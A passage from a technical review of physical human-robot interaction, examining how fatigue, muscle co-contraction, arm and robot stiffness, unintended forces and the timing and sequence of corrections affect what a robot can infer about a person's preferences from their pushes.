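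The drift is probably too slow to affect a brief correction. If it follows the usual time course, with a time constant of 10 seconds, and reaches 20% after 20 seconds, a one-second push loses about 2% of its force and a 15-second push about 18%. The 11% drift in the matching hand applies even less to brief pushes, because the researchers measured it from about two and a half seconds after the hand began to press, when most corrections would be over.

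Drift matters more for an arm under impedance control that a person has to hold off its path, as in the comparison by Losey and colleagues. A press that at first lowered the cup by five centimetres would lower it by only 4.1 after 15 seconds of drift. The person might see the cup rise and press harder, much as the display in the experiment kept the first hand's force constant.

The middle finger also pressed on its sensor, although it was not supposed to press at all. In the first hand, its force rose by an average of 29% during a trial, even with a display. On a robot's handle, an unintended force like this could grow into a slight twist while the intended push weakened, but none of these experiments tested this.

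### Whether corrections tire people

Robot studies give little reason to expect that making corrections tires people's muscles. Over 64 trials in the study by Wang and colleagues, each person made about 32 corrections on a robot arm that followed their pushes readily. In Knorz and colleagues' lightest condition, people made more than eight times that many grips in nine minutes, and their grip force did not decline.

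The same push takes a larger share of a weaker person's strength. For someone who can press with at most 25 newtons, a 10-newton push is 40% of MVC, above the threshold of about 30% for the knee. If the threshold is similar in the arm, this person would tire if they pushed most of the time, but perhaps not if they pushed for a second every minute.

These comparisons also leave out the effort of holding up the arm. A straight arm weighs roughly 35 newtons, and holding it out level takes about 10 newton-metres at the shoulder. Pushing the cup up with 10 newtons, 60 centimetres from the shoulder, adds another 6 newton-metres. Pressing down with the same force removes 6, because the robot then carries part of the arm's weight. A tired person might therefore rest their hand on the robot, and the robot would register a steady downward push that had nothing to do with the cup. This follows from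 the mechanics but is untested.

Hand-guiding, in which a person leads the robot through a whole task, should be more tiring than correcting it. *Enabling Scalable Kinesthetic Teaching via Observer-based Hand-guiding with Active Support* (Tuma, Monetti and colleagues, 2026) notes that collecting demonstrations can take hours and says that fatigue makes the demonstrations worse. In its trials, sixteen people moved a robot arm back and forth between two boxes for only 30 seconds. This took an average of 222 joules with the standard setting, or about 7 watts. The researchers calculated the energy from force and speed, which gives zero for someone pressing on an arm that does not move, however tired they get.

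Other studies of hand-guiding relied on ratings. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), demonstrations by hand took about 20 to 24 seconds on average, and people rated them as less effort than using a joystick or gestures. In *DexDirect* (2026), people rated the workload of moving the arm by hand at 2.01 on average, compared with 3.08 and 3.81 for two teleoperation systems. The largest differences were in mental demand and frustration, and the researchers describe hand-guiding as replacing mental effort with physical effort. Song and colleagues cite fatigue from continuous guidance as a reason to rely on brief corrections.

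*Linearity, Time Invariance, and Passivity of a Novice Person in Human Teleoperation* (2025) provides the closest thing to a measurement over a long session. People followed a moving target by hand in a test the researchers judged about as tiring as an ultrasound exam. A model fitted to one part of the session was on average only 1.1% less accurate on the other parts. But the task did not involve pushing a robot, so it cannot show whether corrections would weaken over several hours.

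### What a robot would infer from a tired person

In the earlier cup example, a 10-newton press raised the weight for carrying the cup low by 0.20. If the person is tired and the same effort produces only 7 newtons, the weight rises by only 0.14. If they also press for a quarter less time, it rises by about 0.105. A robot that treats the strength of a push as a measure of importance would infer that carrying the cup low now matters about half as much to the person.

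The person can push again to correct the remaining error if they still have the energy. If they are too tired and accept a cup held higher than they want, a robot that treats the absence of a push as approval will wrongly infer that they are satisfied with the height.

Satisfied people also make fewer corrections. In *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), people made spoken requests to change an assistive robot's behavior. When it was scratching or bathing them, they typically made over 80% of their requests before the task was 65% complete, and used the later ones for small adjustments. Tired muscles cannot explain this decline because the requests were spoken. A robot that only counts pushes could not tell whether they became less frequent because it had learned well or because the person was tired.

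One way to tell these cases apart is to have the robot keep making the same kinds of mistake. Wang and colleagues did this with a robot that only appeared to learn. People left more of its mistakes uncorrected in the first half of the session than in the second, the opposite of what fatigue would cause. They were probably still learning to judge the robot at first, and they expected to be paid more for each success. The comparison didn't cover how hard people pushed, so their pushes could have weakened even as they left fewer mistakes uncorrected.

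## Co-contraction and the coupling of arm and robot

Two people can press on a robot with the same force while one has a loose arm and the other a stiff one. Muscles can only pull, so each joint has muscles on opposite sides, and the force at the hand comes from the difference between their pulls. When a person tenses both sides at once, which physiologists call co-contraction, the opposing forces partly cancel and the joint stiffens, but the robot's force sensor measures only the difference.

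Suppose the muscles pressing a cup down contribute 30 newtons at the hand and the opposing muscles contribute 20. The sensor reads the difference, 10 newtons. If the person tenses both groups until they contribute 60 and 50 newtons, it still reads 10. But the arm is now stiffer, because a muscle's stiffness rises roughly in proportion to its force. The stiffnesses of opposing muscles add up, since both resist when something moves the hand. If every newton of muscle force adds 3 newtons per metre (an illustrative figure), the arm's stiffness rises from 150 newtons per metre to 330. A 3-newton knock would then move the hand 0.9 centimetres instead of 2.

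### Why people stiffen their arms

A stiff arm resists a disturbance at once, whereas a reaction to a touch usually takes about 155 milliseconds, according to Mohammadi Beirami, Regmi and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding human arm stiffness modulation in overground pHRI*. *Co-contraction embodies uncertainty* presents a model of movement in which co-contraction increases with uncertainty about outside disturbances. If people know that a push is coming, they can plan a force to cancel it. If the push comes only half the time, the planned force will be wrong half the time, so stiffening the arm by co-contraction is safer.

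*Movement predictability modulates sensorimotor processing* describes earlier experiments in which people stiffened their joints when disturbances made a task unstable or unpredictable. People also grip too hard and tense their forearms when an object's weight changes unexpectedly.

Practice reduces co-contraction. Takagi, Furuta and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral and physiological correlates of kinetically tracking a chaotic target*, had 19 people hold a robot's handle and follow a target that moved in irregular loops. Over 40 trials of 45 seconds each, their co-contraction fell, and some of them began to anticipate the target's sudden turns instead of reacting to them. A new user may therefore hold their arm stiffer than an experienced user does when correcting a robot, even if both want the same thing.

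Uncertainty does not always make people stiffen their arms. Mohammadi Beirami and colleagues analysed an experiment in which a robot led ten blindfolded people by the hand as they walked, either straight on or around a turn. The robot sometimes gave the hand a brief 3-newton push to measure the arm's stiffness. People's arms were less stiff at the point where the robot might go either way than after a turn, when they knew its direction. The researchers suggest that people loosened their arms to feel the robot's movements better. The average elbow angle at the moment of the push differed by only 2.4 degrees between the two situations, so muscle tension probably explains more of the difference in stiffness than posture does.

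In *Physically interacting humans regulate muscle coactivation to improve visuo-haptic perception*, pairs of people followed the same moving target while a virtual bar joined their wrists. How much each person tensed their muscles affected how much of their partner's movement they could feel.

The two sets of findings are compatible if people stiffen against disturbances they want to resist and relax when they want to follow. A person correcting a robot has reasons to do both, because they oppose its movement but also need to feel how it responds. None of these experiments asked people to correct a robot, so they do not show whether people would mostly stiffen or relax.

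### Noisier muscles and a steadier hand

Co-contraction should make a person's push less steady. Muscles produce more variable force when they work harder, an effect called signal-dependent noise, and the independent fluctuations of opposing muscles don't cancel the way their average forces do. If the force of each muscle group in the example varies independently by 4%, the standard deviation of the net force is 1.4 newtons when the groups pull with 30 and 20 newtons, and 3.1 newtons when they pull with 60 and 50. The average push is 10 newtons in both cases, so its coefficient of variation rises from 14% to 31%.

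Yet people co-contract more when they need to be precise. In *Optimal Impedance Control for Task Achievement in the Presence of Signal-Dependent Noise* (Osu, Kamimura and colleagues, 2004), nine men bent or straightened the elbow to move the hand into a target circle. When the circle's radius shrank from 3.5 to 1.5 centimetres, the men stiffened the elbow by about 11%, mainly in the second half of the movement, and their stopping points were less scattered. Some of the reduction in scatter occurred because the researchers analysed only movements that ended inside the circle.

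A second experiment gives better evidence. Nine men, five of whom had also taken part in the first, aimed for a small point with the arm relaxed, moderately tense or very tense, while a screen showed their muscle activity. Estimated stiffness almost tripled between the relaxed and very tense conditions. The muscle signals and the elbow's torque both became more variable, as expected from signal-dependent noise. But the hand finished closer to the point when the arm was moderately or very tense than when it was relaxed.

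Part of the explanation is that a stiff arm moves less in response to a given fluctuation in force. In the example, the noise and the stiffness both roughly double, so dividing the noise by the stiffness gives a position error of about 1 centimetre for both the loose and the stiff arm. Co-contraction would then leave the scatter in position unchanged while making the arm much better at resisting outside knocks.

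This fits a result from Osu and colleagues. As the men tensed their arms, they stopped closer to the target, but the scatter of their final positions showed no clear trend. If the scatter stayed about the same, the average stopping point must have moved closer to the target, so co-contraction seems to have reduced bias more than noise. The researchers also mention the simpler possibility that people paid more attention when they had to tense their muscles.

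The men did not stiffen their arms this much when free to choose, even though doing so would have made them more accurate. They seem to have accepted some error to save effort. A loose, slightly inaccurate correction to a robot therefore does not necessarily mean that the person does not care about the result.

Tensing the arm can steady the hand but make the force reading noisier. The hand can barely move against a stiff robot, so most of the extra muscle noise reaches the sensor. Tensing the arm in the example raises the noise at the sensor from 1.3 to 2.3 newtons if the robot's stiffness is 1,000 newtons per metre, but only from 0.8 to 1.2 newtons if it is 200. The people who try hardest to be precise might therefore give the noisiest force signals on a stiff robot.

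### What a tense arm can feel

Tensing the arm also makes it harder to feel what the robot is doing. In *Sensing small interaction forces through proprioception*, Rashid, Burns and Song (2021) tested 20 blindfolded adults, who held a robot's handle while the robot pushed their hand left, right, forwards or backwards. The push built up over about three seconds to 1 or 2 newtons, slowly enough to avoid triggering a stretch reflex. People gripped the handle lightly in half of the trials, and in the other half they gripped it hard enough to bring their forearm muscles to 70 to 80% of maximum activity. They then said which way the robot had pushed.

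| Robot's push | Grip | Arm stiffness (newtons per metre) | Force divided by stiffness (millimetres) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 newtons | Light | 225 | 8.9 | 99% |
| 1 newton | Light | 167 | 6.0 | 87% |
| 2 newtons | Tight | 373 | 5.4 | 80% |
| 1 newton | Tight | 315 | 3.2 | 35% |

Arm stiffness ranged from 167 to 373 newtons per metre, but the robot also pushed harder when the arm was stiffest. The stronger push partly made up for the added stiffness, so correct answers fell only from 87% to 80%. When the robot pushed with 1 newton in both cases, tightening the grip raised the stiffness from 167 to 315 newtons per metre and reduced correct answers from 87% to 35%. Guessing among four directions would give 25%, although the researchers also counted a failure to answer as an error.

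Rashid and colleagues argue that people sense small forces partly by feeling their arm move. The fourth column of the table supports this. It gives a rough estimate of how far each push would move the hand, and accuracy falls as that distance shrinks. But a tight grip also dulls the sense of pressure in the palm. People usually notice a change in pressure only if it exceeds about 8 to 10%, and 1 newton adds only 3 to 5% to a grip of 20 to 30 newtons. The experiment could not fully separate the two explanations, because the same grip stiffened the arm and squeezed the palm.

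Someone who grips a robot tightly to correct it may therefore miss a small change in how it pushes back. If the robot has already started to lower the cup, they might keep pressing until they see it move. Rashid and colleagues point out that the robot's sensors, by contrast, do not become less sensitive when it holds its arm stiffly.

### How the robot changes the force

The force of a correction also depends on how the robot responds to being moved. Under a common form of impedance control, the force $F$ that a person has to apply is

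$F = M\ddot{x} + B(\dot{x} - \dot{x}_r) + K(x - x_r)$

where $x$ is the actual position of the gripper and $x_r$ its planned position at that moment. One dot marks a velocity and two dots an acceleration. The person feels $M$ as the robot's mass, and $B$ and $K$ are its damping and stiffness. The controller creates much of this behaviour, so a heavy arm can feel light.

Only the last term matters if the planned path is straight, the speed is constant, and the person holds the gripper a steady distance from the path. At a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, a 10-newton press keeps a cup 5 centimetres below its planned height, as before. At 1,000 newtons per metre, the same displacement takes 50 newtons. The walking robot that Mohammadi Beirami and colleagues studied had a stiffness of 75 newtons per metre, so the same displacement would take about 4 newtons. Edraki, Serré and colleagues (2026),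 in *Force-velocity coupling limits human adaptation in physical human–robot interaction*, used a robot with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre. Moving it 5 centimetres would take 500 newtons, far more than most people could apply with one hand.

The mass and damping matter when the person moves the gripper quickly. Suppose the robot feels like a 2-kilogram mass with a damping of 20 newton-seconds per metre, and someone smoothly presses it down by 5 centimetres in half a second. Accelerating the mass takes up to 2.3 newtons and overcoming the damping takes up to 3.8, on top of the force from the spring. If the same movement takes a quarter of a second, these figures rise to 9.2 and 7.5 newtons. A robot that interprets force as strength of preference could therefore infer a stronger preference when the person is only moving faster.

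In practice, people may not push until the cup has moved exactly as far as they intended. As in the earlier model of misdirected pushes, their arm acts somewhat like a spring, so the hand settles between the place they are aiming for and the robot's path. If they aim a distance $d$ away from that path, the force at the sensor is

$F = \dfrac{k_{\text{arm}}\, k_{\text{robot}}}{k_{\text{arm}} + k_{\text{robot}}}\, d$

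where $k$ again stands for stiffness. The table shows the result when the person aims 5 centimetres lower each time, using the loose and stiff arms from the first example.

| Arm stiffness (newtons per metre) | Robot stiffness (newtons per metre) | Measured force (newtons) | Actual displacement (centimetres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 200 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| 330 | 200 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| 150 | 1,000 | 6.5 | 0.7 |
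| 330 | 1,000 | 12.4 | 1.2 |

The largest force is almost three times the smallest, although the person wanted the same thing in every case. The displacements vary even more. A robot can correct for its own stiffness, but it usually has no measurement of how stiff the person's arm is. These figures describe the start of a correction better than the end, when the person has seen how far the cup moved.

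Bajcsy and colleagues' rule does not account for the stiffness of the arm or the robot, because $\mu$, which converts force into distance, is fixed. If engineers made the robot's spring five times stiffer and left $\mu$ unchanged, a person would need to apply 10 newtons instead of 2 to lower the cup by 1 centimetre. In the earlier cup example, the weight for carrying the cup low would then rise by 0.20 instead of 0.04.

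### Forces nobody intends

A robot can also measure a force when the person is not trying to correct it. If someone rests a hand on a moving robot arm, the robot has to drag the hand along, and the sensor registers the hand's resistance. In the spring model, a hand that lags 2 centimetres behind the robot pulls back with 3 newtons if the person's arm is loose and 6.6 newtons if it is stiff.

Even people who try to follow a robot without pushing it exert some force, especially if it moves in an unfamiliar way. People naturally slow down on sharp bends and speed up on straighter stretches. The relationship is roughly

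$v = C r^{\beta}$

where $v$ is the speed of the hand, $r$ is the radius of the bend and $C$ is a constant that sets the overall pace. In human movement, $\beta$ is usually close to 1/3. A robot can ignore this pattern and take every bend at the same speed.

In *Velocity-curvature patterns limit human-robot physical interaction* (Maurice, Huber, Hogan and Sternad, 2018), people held a robot that moved around an ellipse. They exerted more unwanted force when the robot's speed did not follow the human pattern. Practice reduced the force slightly, and showing people how hard they were pushing helped, but neither eliminated it. Edraki and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original study, note that nobody checked how firmly people held the handle, so they might have reduced the force by loosening their grip.

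The new study corrected this with a sensor that set off a buzzer when the grip became too weak. Fifty-nine students took part in its two experiments. The robot traced an ellipse 30 centimetres long and 10 wide every three seconds, and the students had to move with it without dragging or pushing. The researchers tried three values of $\beta$. With 0, the robot's speed was constant. With 1/3, it moved three times as fast along the flattest parts of the ellipse as around its ends, and with 2/3, nine times as fast.

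The students exerted the least force when the robot followed the human pattern, but they still exerted some. The unwanted forces were typically around 1 to 2 newtons. Reversing the robot's direction made little difference, which suggests that the mechanics of the arm were not the main cause.

The errors were systematic. When the robot kept a constant speed, it took the sharp bends faster than a person would, and the students held it back there. When it exaggerated the human pattern, it took the bends too slowly, and they tended to push it forwards. In both cases, the force depended on how far the robot's rate of turning differed from the human rate at that point. These forces would therefore bias a robot that treated them as corrections.

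In the second experiment, groups of students practiced following the robot for about an hour a day on three days. Those who saw a cursor turn red when they pushed too hard learned to exert less force at the two unnatural speed patterns, but those who wore blindfolds did not improve at any pattern. People who work with a robot for days may therefore keep pushing it without meaning to unless something shows them they are doing it.

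Some of this force comes from the arm's inertia. A hand moving around a bend needs an inward force, which the robot has to provide if the person's muscles do not. For a 3-kilogram mass, about that of an arm, the calculated force at the ends of the ellipse is 2 newtons with the human speed pattern and about 9 newtons at constant speed.

Edraki and colleagues attached a 3-kilogram weight to the robot and compared the forces it produced with those produced by two people. When the people let the robot drag their arm, the sideways force rose and fell around the ellipse much as it did with the weight. When they actively followed the robot, they exerted less force with every speed pattern. Their force stopped resembling the weight's only with the human speed pattern, where they had therefore largely compensated for their arm's inertia. Two people are too few to show how common this is, but the result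 suggests that part of the unwanted force is passive resistance that people fail to cancel.

Another possible cause is that people mispredict where the robot is going. They may also be unable to control force and movement separately, as *Dynamic Primitives Limit Human Force Regulation During Motion* concluded.

A force of 1 or 2 newtons is small compared with a deliberate 10-newton press. A robot could ignore it with a threshold, but would then miss gentle corrections. Without a threshold, a steady pull of 1.5 newtons for seven seconds would change the weights about as much as a 10-newton press for one second. On an ellipse, forces in opposite directions would partly cancel, but whether they would when a robot carries a cup to a table depends on the route.

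### Muscle signals as a second measurement

A force sensor measures only the net force, so it gives the same reading when opposing muscles pull with 30 and 20 newtons as when they pull with 60 and 50. Electromyography (EMG), which records the electrical activity of each muscle group through electrodes on the skin, can help distinguish these cases. The difference in activity between the groups indicates the net force, and the sum indicates the stiffness.

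Höppner, Große-Dunker and colleagues (2017), in *Key Insights into Hand Biomechanics*, tested this on the grip between thumb and index finger. Ten people pinched a device that suddenly lengthened by 7.5 millimetres. The researchers calculated stiffness from the change in force within about 33 milliseconds, before reflexes could affect it. When people gripped normally, stiffness rose in step with force. When they deliberately co-contracted, their grip was stiffer at the same force. At the highest force level compared, co-contraction raised average stiffness from 40% to 66% of each person's maximum.

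Muscle signals and grip force together explained 72% of the variation in stiffness, whereas muscle signals alone explained only 33% of the variation in force. Because the stiffness estimate also used the measured force, which is closely related to stiffness, we cannot conclude from these figures that muscle signals alone predict stiffness better than they predict force. For a robot that already has a force sensor, however, the combined estimate is the relevant one.

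An arm has many more muscles than a single opposing pair, and some of them act on two joints. Borzelli, Pastorelli and colleagues (2023), in *Virtual Stiffness*, therefore split the whole pattern of muscle activity into a part that produces force at the hand and a part that cancels out. For example, if two opposing muscles have activity of 30 and 20, the part that cancels is 25 in each, and the remaining +5 and −5 produce the force. If the activity rises to 60 and 50, the part that produces force stays the same, but the part that cancels rises to 55 in each. The researchers use the size of the part that cancels to estimate stiffness.

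Tests of the method used a computer model with two joints and six muscles, and recordings from 12 muscles in eight people. The people pushed in different directions with the forearm fixed in place while a cursor shook on a screen. Tensing opposing muscles steadied the cursor, because the computer converted the muscle activity that cancelled out into stiffness in real time. The method requires knowing how much force each muscle produces at the hand, which changes with the arm's posture, so on a moving robot the computer would have to keep updating these values.

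An estimate of arm stiffness could make a push easier to interpret. In the earlier table, a person with a stiff arm aimed 5 centimetres lower and pressed on the soft robot with 6.2 newtons. A robot that treated the arm as loose would estimate that the person had aimed 7.3 centimetres lower. If muscle signals showed that the arm was stiff, the robot could recover the right distance. This depends on the arm behaving like a simple spring, and none of these studies tested this adjustment with a learning robot.

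Muscle signals might also help to identify passive force. If the sensor registers a pull while the muscles are almost inactive, the robot is probably dragging a relaxed arm. But muscle activity does not show that a person wants the robot to change course, because people also use their muscles to follow a robot. The two people whom Edraki and colleagues tested exerted less force when they did so.

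The electrodes are another obstacle. Borzelli and colleagues cleaned the skin with alcohol and placed a separate sensor over each muscle, which may be practical for someone who wears an exoskeleton but not for someone who occasionally nudges a robot. A robot could instead measure stiffness by giving the hand a small push and recording how far it moves, as the walking robot did. But Borzelli and colleagues warn that such pushes can disrupt the task, and a person making a correction might well push back.

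## What the timing and order of corrections add

A person who means to press a robot with 10 newtons may press with 8 or 12, but they start pressing at the same moment. A robot can therefore learn from whether and when a person intervenes, and errors in force mostly don't affect this information. The exception is a robot with a force threshold, which registers a weak push slightly later than a strong one.

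Bajcsy and colleagues' update rule makes little use of timing. The time of a push determines only where the robot's path bends, and the robot learns nothing while the person isn't touching it.

### From a moment to a goal

In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) treated a person's decision to step in or not as feedback. They counted the robot's behaviour as good enough when the person did not step in, and counted whatever it did just before an intervention as bad.

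Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, modeled the decision as a probability. In their model, people compare what they would do with what they expect the robot to do, because they cannot see its next action in advance. In simplified form,

$P(\text{intervene}) = \Phi\left(\dfrac{V_h - V_r - c}{\sigma}\right)$

where $V_h$ is the value of the person's own action and $V_r$ is the value they expect from the robot's. The person's tolerance, $c$, is the difference at which they are equally likely to step in or hold back, and $\sigma$ is how inconsistent they are. The function $\Phi$ uses a bell curve to convert the result into a probability. If $c$ is 1 and $\sigma$ is 0.5, the person intervenes 16% of the time when their own action is better by 0.5, and 84% of the time when it is better by 1.5.

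In their study of correction timing, Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate this kind of probability from the robot's motion. For each goal the person might have, the network estimates the probability that they would have intervened by each moment. Subtracting the estimate for one moment from the estimate for the next gives the probability that they intervene at exactly that time. If every goal is equally likely at first, Bayes' rule gives

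$P(g \mid t_c, \xi) = \dfrac{P(t_c \mid g, \xi)}{\sum_{\hat{g}} P(t_c \mid \hat{g}, \xi)}$

where $g$ is a goal, $t_c$ is the moment of intervention, $\xi$ is the robot's planned path, and the sum runs over all the possible goals $\hat{g}$.

Suppose a robot is carrying a block towards the left of two holes. If the left hole is correct, the probability that the person would have intervened by now has just risen from 4% to 5%, so there is a 1% chance that they intervene at this moment. If the right-hand hole is correct, the probability has risen from 50% to 56%, a 6% chance. An intervention now therefore makes the right-hand hole six times as likely as the left, or 86% likely. If the person still has not intervened, the left hole is 68% likely, because the chance of their waiting this long is 95% if the left hole is correct and 44% if the right-hand one is. Wang and colleagues inferred goals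 only from trials in which people intervened, so they did not test the calculation for a person who has not intervened.

### Where timing helped

The data came from the 7,435 trials of the shape-placing study with 120 people. The network used seven features of the robot's motion. It was better at predicting whether and when people would intervene than a version that used only path efficiency, a common measure in Boltzmann-rational models.

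The researchers then removed one feature at a time to find out which ones mattered. Predictions generally got worse when they removed efficiency or the measure of whether the robot was heading straight for the goal, but they improved when the distance to the goal was removed. People seem to respond more to whether the robot is moving as they expect than to how far it still has to go.

Timing also helped the robot infer the goal from the start of a correction. A model that combined timing with where the person grasped the gripper and their initial velocity did better than a model that used only timing or one that used only grasp position and velocity. This held for corrections made in the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the path. When the researchers also included later corrections, adding timing made the estimate worse, probably because people who intervene that late often grasp the gripper close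 to the right hole.

The benefit therefore applied to a minority of corrections, because only 876 of the 3,585 (about a quarter) came before the robot had completed 90% of its path.

Timing did not help with the more precise task of identifying where the gripper could release each shape and still have it drop into the hole. The release point alone was a good guide to the acceptable positions, which the researchers determined from 100,000 simulated drops per shape.

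The combined model also assumes that timing and place are independent evidence. This was reasonable for horizontal position, which had almost no correlation with timing. But timing had a correlation of −0.60 with the height of the grasp, because the gripper descends as it nears the board. Height did not matter for finding a hole. When someone wants a cup carried lower, it does, and a robot using this model might then count the same evidence twice.

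### Before and after the intervention

Wang and Fitzgerald used those 876 earlier corrections to learn a value function, which assigns a score to each moment of the robot's motion. They trained it on pairs of moments or paths in which one should score higher than the other.

Some pairs came from after the intervention, where the corrected path should score higher than the one it replaced. The researchers compared either the two whole paths or 30 matching points along them. Other pairs came from before the intervention. One version assumed that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse until the person stepped in, so each moment should score lower than the one before. Another assumed that it first improved and then got worse.

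They tested the value functions on inferring the goal and on forecasting how soon the person would intervene.

| Pairs used for training | Error in inferring the goal (0 is perfect) | Error in forecasting the intervention (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| After: whole paths | 0.70 | 1.12 |
| After: matching points | 0.07 | 1.18 |
| Before: better, then worse | 0.24 | 1.11 |
| Before: steadily worse | 0.16 | 0.94 |

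Matching points after the intervention worked best for inferring the goal, and a steady decline before it worked best for forecasting interventions. This makes sense because the corrected path leads towards the goal, while the motion beforehand prompted the person to act. In the final comparison, a model that combined the two methods inferred goals slightly better than either alone and forecast interventions almost as well as the steady-decline method, but none of these differences was significant.

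The order of events mattered too, since shuffling the scores leading up to an intervention made forecasts worse for five of the six models the researchers compared. The combined model worked about as well on people whose corrections were not in its training data.

The value functions in the table were neural networks. Versions that added up weighted features, as Bajcsy and colleagues' robot does, were much worse at inferring goals, with errors of at least 1.57. But they used different features from that robot's, so this doesn't show that the robot's weighted sum would fail.

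These results do not yet show that a robot could use this approach in practice. The researchers trained the value functions using the correct goals, which a robot learning someone's private preferences would not have. The forecasts covered only trials in which the person eventually intervened, so they predicted when an intervention would happen but not whether one would. Nobody has yet tested whether people correct a robot less when these value functions are used to change how it moves.

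*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) extends the comparison to the next several steps the robot was about to take, assuming that the person would make the same correction at each one. Looking further ahead covers more of the dangerous situations but makes the assumption less likely to be true.

### Early, late and needless interventions

People may correct the same mistake at different times, depending on what they think of the robot. In the study of robot competence, Wang and colleagues found that people corrected the good robot after about 13.5 seconds, with 14 to 16% of its path left, and the poor one after 14.3 to 14.8 seconds, with only 4 to 5% left.

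The researchers reported this difference when the robot took an efficient path and when it exaggerated its motion to make its goal obvious, but not when it hid its goal by first heading towards other holes. They treated 1,950 corrections from 60 people as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

A robot that treats an early intervention as a sign of a serious mistake could therefore misjudge its mistakes as it improves. In the MILE formula, people's tolerance $c$ would shrink as the robot got better, so the robot would have to keep re-estimating it.

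Wang and colleagues also concluded that people made more needless corrections to the good robot and missed more of the poor robot's failures, but their published rates do not match their counts. The 30 people who supervised the poor robot saw 1,440 moves that were going to fail and 480 that were going to succeed. If they had missed 11.3% of the failures and corrected 2.0% of the successes, as published, they would have made about 1,290 corrections, rather than the 1,411 the paper analyses.

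The numbers would fit if the researchers had divided by the wrong totals. The 11.3% would then be the share of uncorrected moves that were failures, not the share of failures that people left uncorrected. People would have missed 7.1% of the good robot's failures and 4.1% of the poor one's, as the researchers had originally predicted. They would also have needlessly corrected roughly 6% of each robot's successful moves. The difference in timing does not depend on these rates.

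On the same reading, a robot that treats the absence of a correction as approval would misjudge 11.3% of its uncorrected moves if it was the poor robot, but only 2.8% if it was the good one, mainly because the good robot failed less often. The researchers, however, advise relying less on silence when the robot is competent. They also point out that missed corrections do more harm than needless ones, because a missed correction can teach the robot that a failure was a success, while a needless one still takes the shape to the right hole.

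People also need time to notice a problem, decide to act and reach for the robot. If this takes half a second and the gripper moves at 20 centimetres per second, the gripper will be 10 centimetres past the point that prompted the correction when the push begins. A learning algorithm that links the correction to the robot's motion at the moment of contact will therefore identify the wrong part of the path as the problem.

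Longer delays have other causes. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, suggest that people may be distracted, may not notice small errors until they add up, or may wait to see whether the robot recovers. In their model, a person intervenes when the errors over a recent stretch of motion add up to more than a threshold. If each step adds one unit of error, an attentive person with a threshold of 5 intervenes soon after the fifth step, while a distracted person with a threshold of 20 intervenes soon after the twentieth.

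Zhu and colleagues expect people to intervene later as they come to trust a robot, whereas Wang and colleagues found that people corrected the better robot earlier. Both could be true if trust makes people less attentive over a long session but quicker to object when they see a mistake, though neither study tested this.

Zhu and colleagues showed in simulations that late interventions make poor training data. A simulated humanoid earned an average reward of 4,165 after training on prompt interventions and 3,343 after training on the same amount of data from late ones. In a driving simulation with human supervisors, a method like Spencer and colleagues', which treats motion without an intervention as good, crashed or left the road in every run. Zhu and colleagues' own method did so in 34% of runs when the supervisors also rated how late each intervention had been on a four-level scale. None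 of these experiments involved physical pushes, but people correcting a robot arm could just as easily say afterwards how late they were.

Tolerance differs between people as well as between robots. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) reports that novices supervising a mobile robot waited for clear signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping. An experienced operator stepped in because the route was inefficient, and later said the robot would probably have corrected itself if they had been more patient. A robot that used one threshold for everyone would infer that the novices had lower standards.

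People can also notice that something is wrong without knowing how to fix it. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot by remote control and tended to intervene when its progress stalled. Their actions were better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections. In that setting, an intervention may have been more reliable evidence of a problem than of how to fix it, though remote control is probably harder than pushing an arm by hand.

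### Pushes that belong together

Sometimes a person needs several pushes to express one preference. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* gives the example of two robot arms carrying a full bag of groceries towards a wet part of a table. The person can push only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm away from the wet area also moves it closer to the second arm and squeezes the bag. The person then pushes the second arm in the same direction to restore the bag's shape. A robot that interprets the first push in isolation will learn that the person does not mind squeezing the bag.

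A single arm can lose information in a similar way. Because Bajcsy and colleagues' rule adds up the changes from each push, a hard press down followed by a light push up produces about the same weights as the same two pushes in the opposite order. A person watching the first sequence would probably interpret the light push as correcting an overshoot.

The researchers' solution is to score the whole sequence under each possible set of preference weights $\theta$:

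$D = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \delta^{K-i} R(\xi_H^i; \theta) - \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{K} \lVert a_H^i \rVert^2$

Here $K$ is the number of pushes, $a_H^i$ is the $i$-th push, and $R(\xi_H^i; \theta)$ is the reward for the path after that push. The number $\delta$ reduces the influence of earlier paths, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on effort. A good sequence leads to a good final path without passing through very bad ones or wasting effort.

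The robot compares this score with the best score that any sequence of $K$ pushes could have earned under the same weights. If the person cared only about avoiding the wet area, their effort to restore the bag's shape would have been wasted. Their sequence would then score below the best one, and the robot would assign those weights a lower probability. Finding the best sequence is slow, so the robot does it in advance for each set of weights it will consider.

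Nine people tested the method on two real arms, making five attempts each. The robot had to pick which of three sets of weights was right.

| What the robot learned from | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| The whole sequence of pushes | 82% |
| Only the final path | 53% |
| Each push separately | 31% |

Interpreting each push separately was no more accurate than guessing, which would be right 33% of the time. The final path was not enough either, because people could not keep both the route and the shape of the bag right throughout.

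The advantage of learning from the whole sequence of corrections depends on the task. In a simulation, 15 people used arrow keys to correct either one robot or a pair. The final path was about as informative as the sequence with one robot, but clearly less informative with two. One arm carrying a cup is probably closer to the one-robot case, unless each push that lowers the cup also tips it. The experimenters also told participants which preferences to convey, and a robot with many features would have to consider far more sets of weights than the three in the simulation.

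### The time course of a single push

The order of events within one push can also be informative. Song and colleagues designed TATIC to sort brief pushes into five instructions. Its neural network takes in a short window of recent measurements, including the strength and direction of the force and where on the arm the person is pushing.

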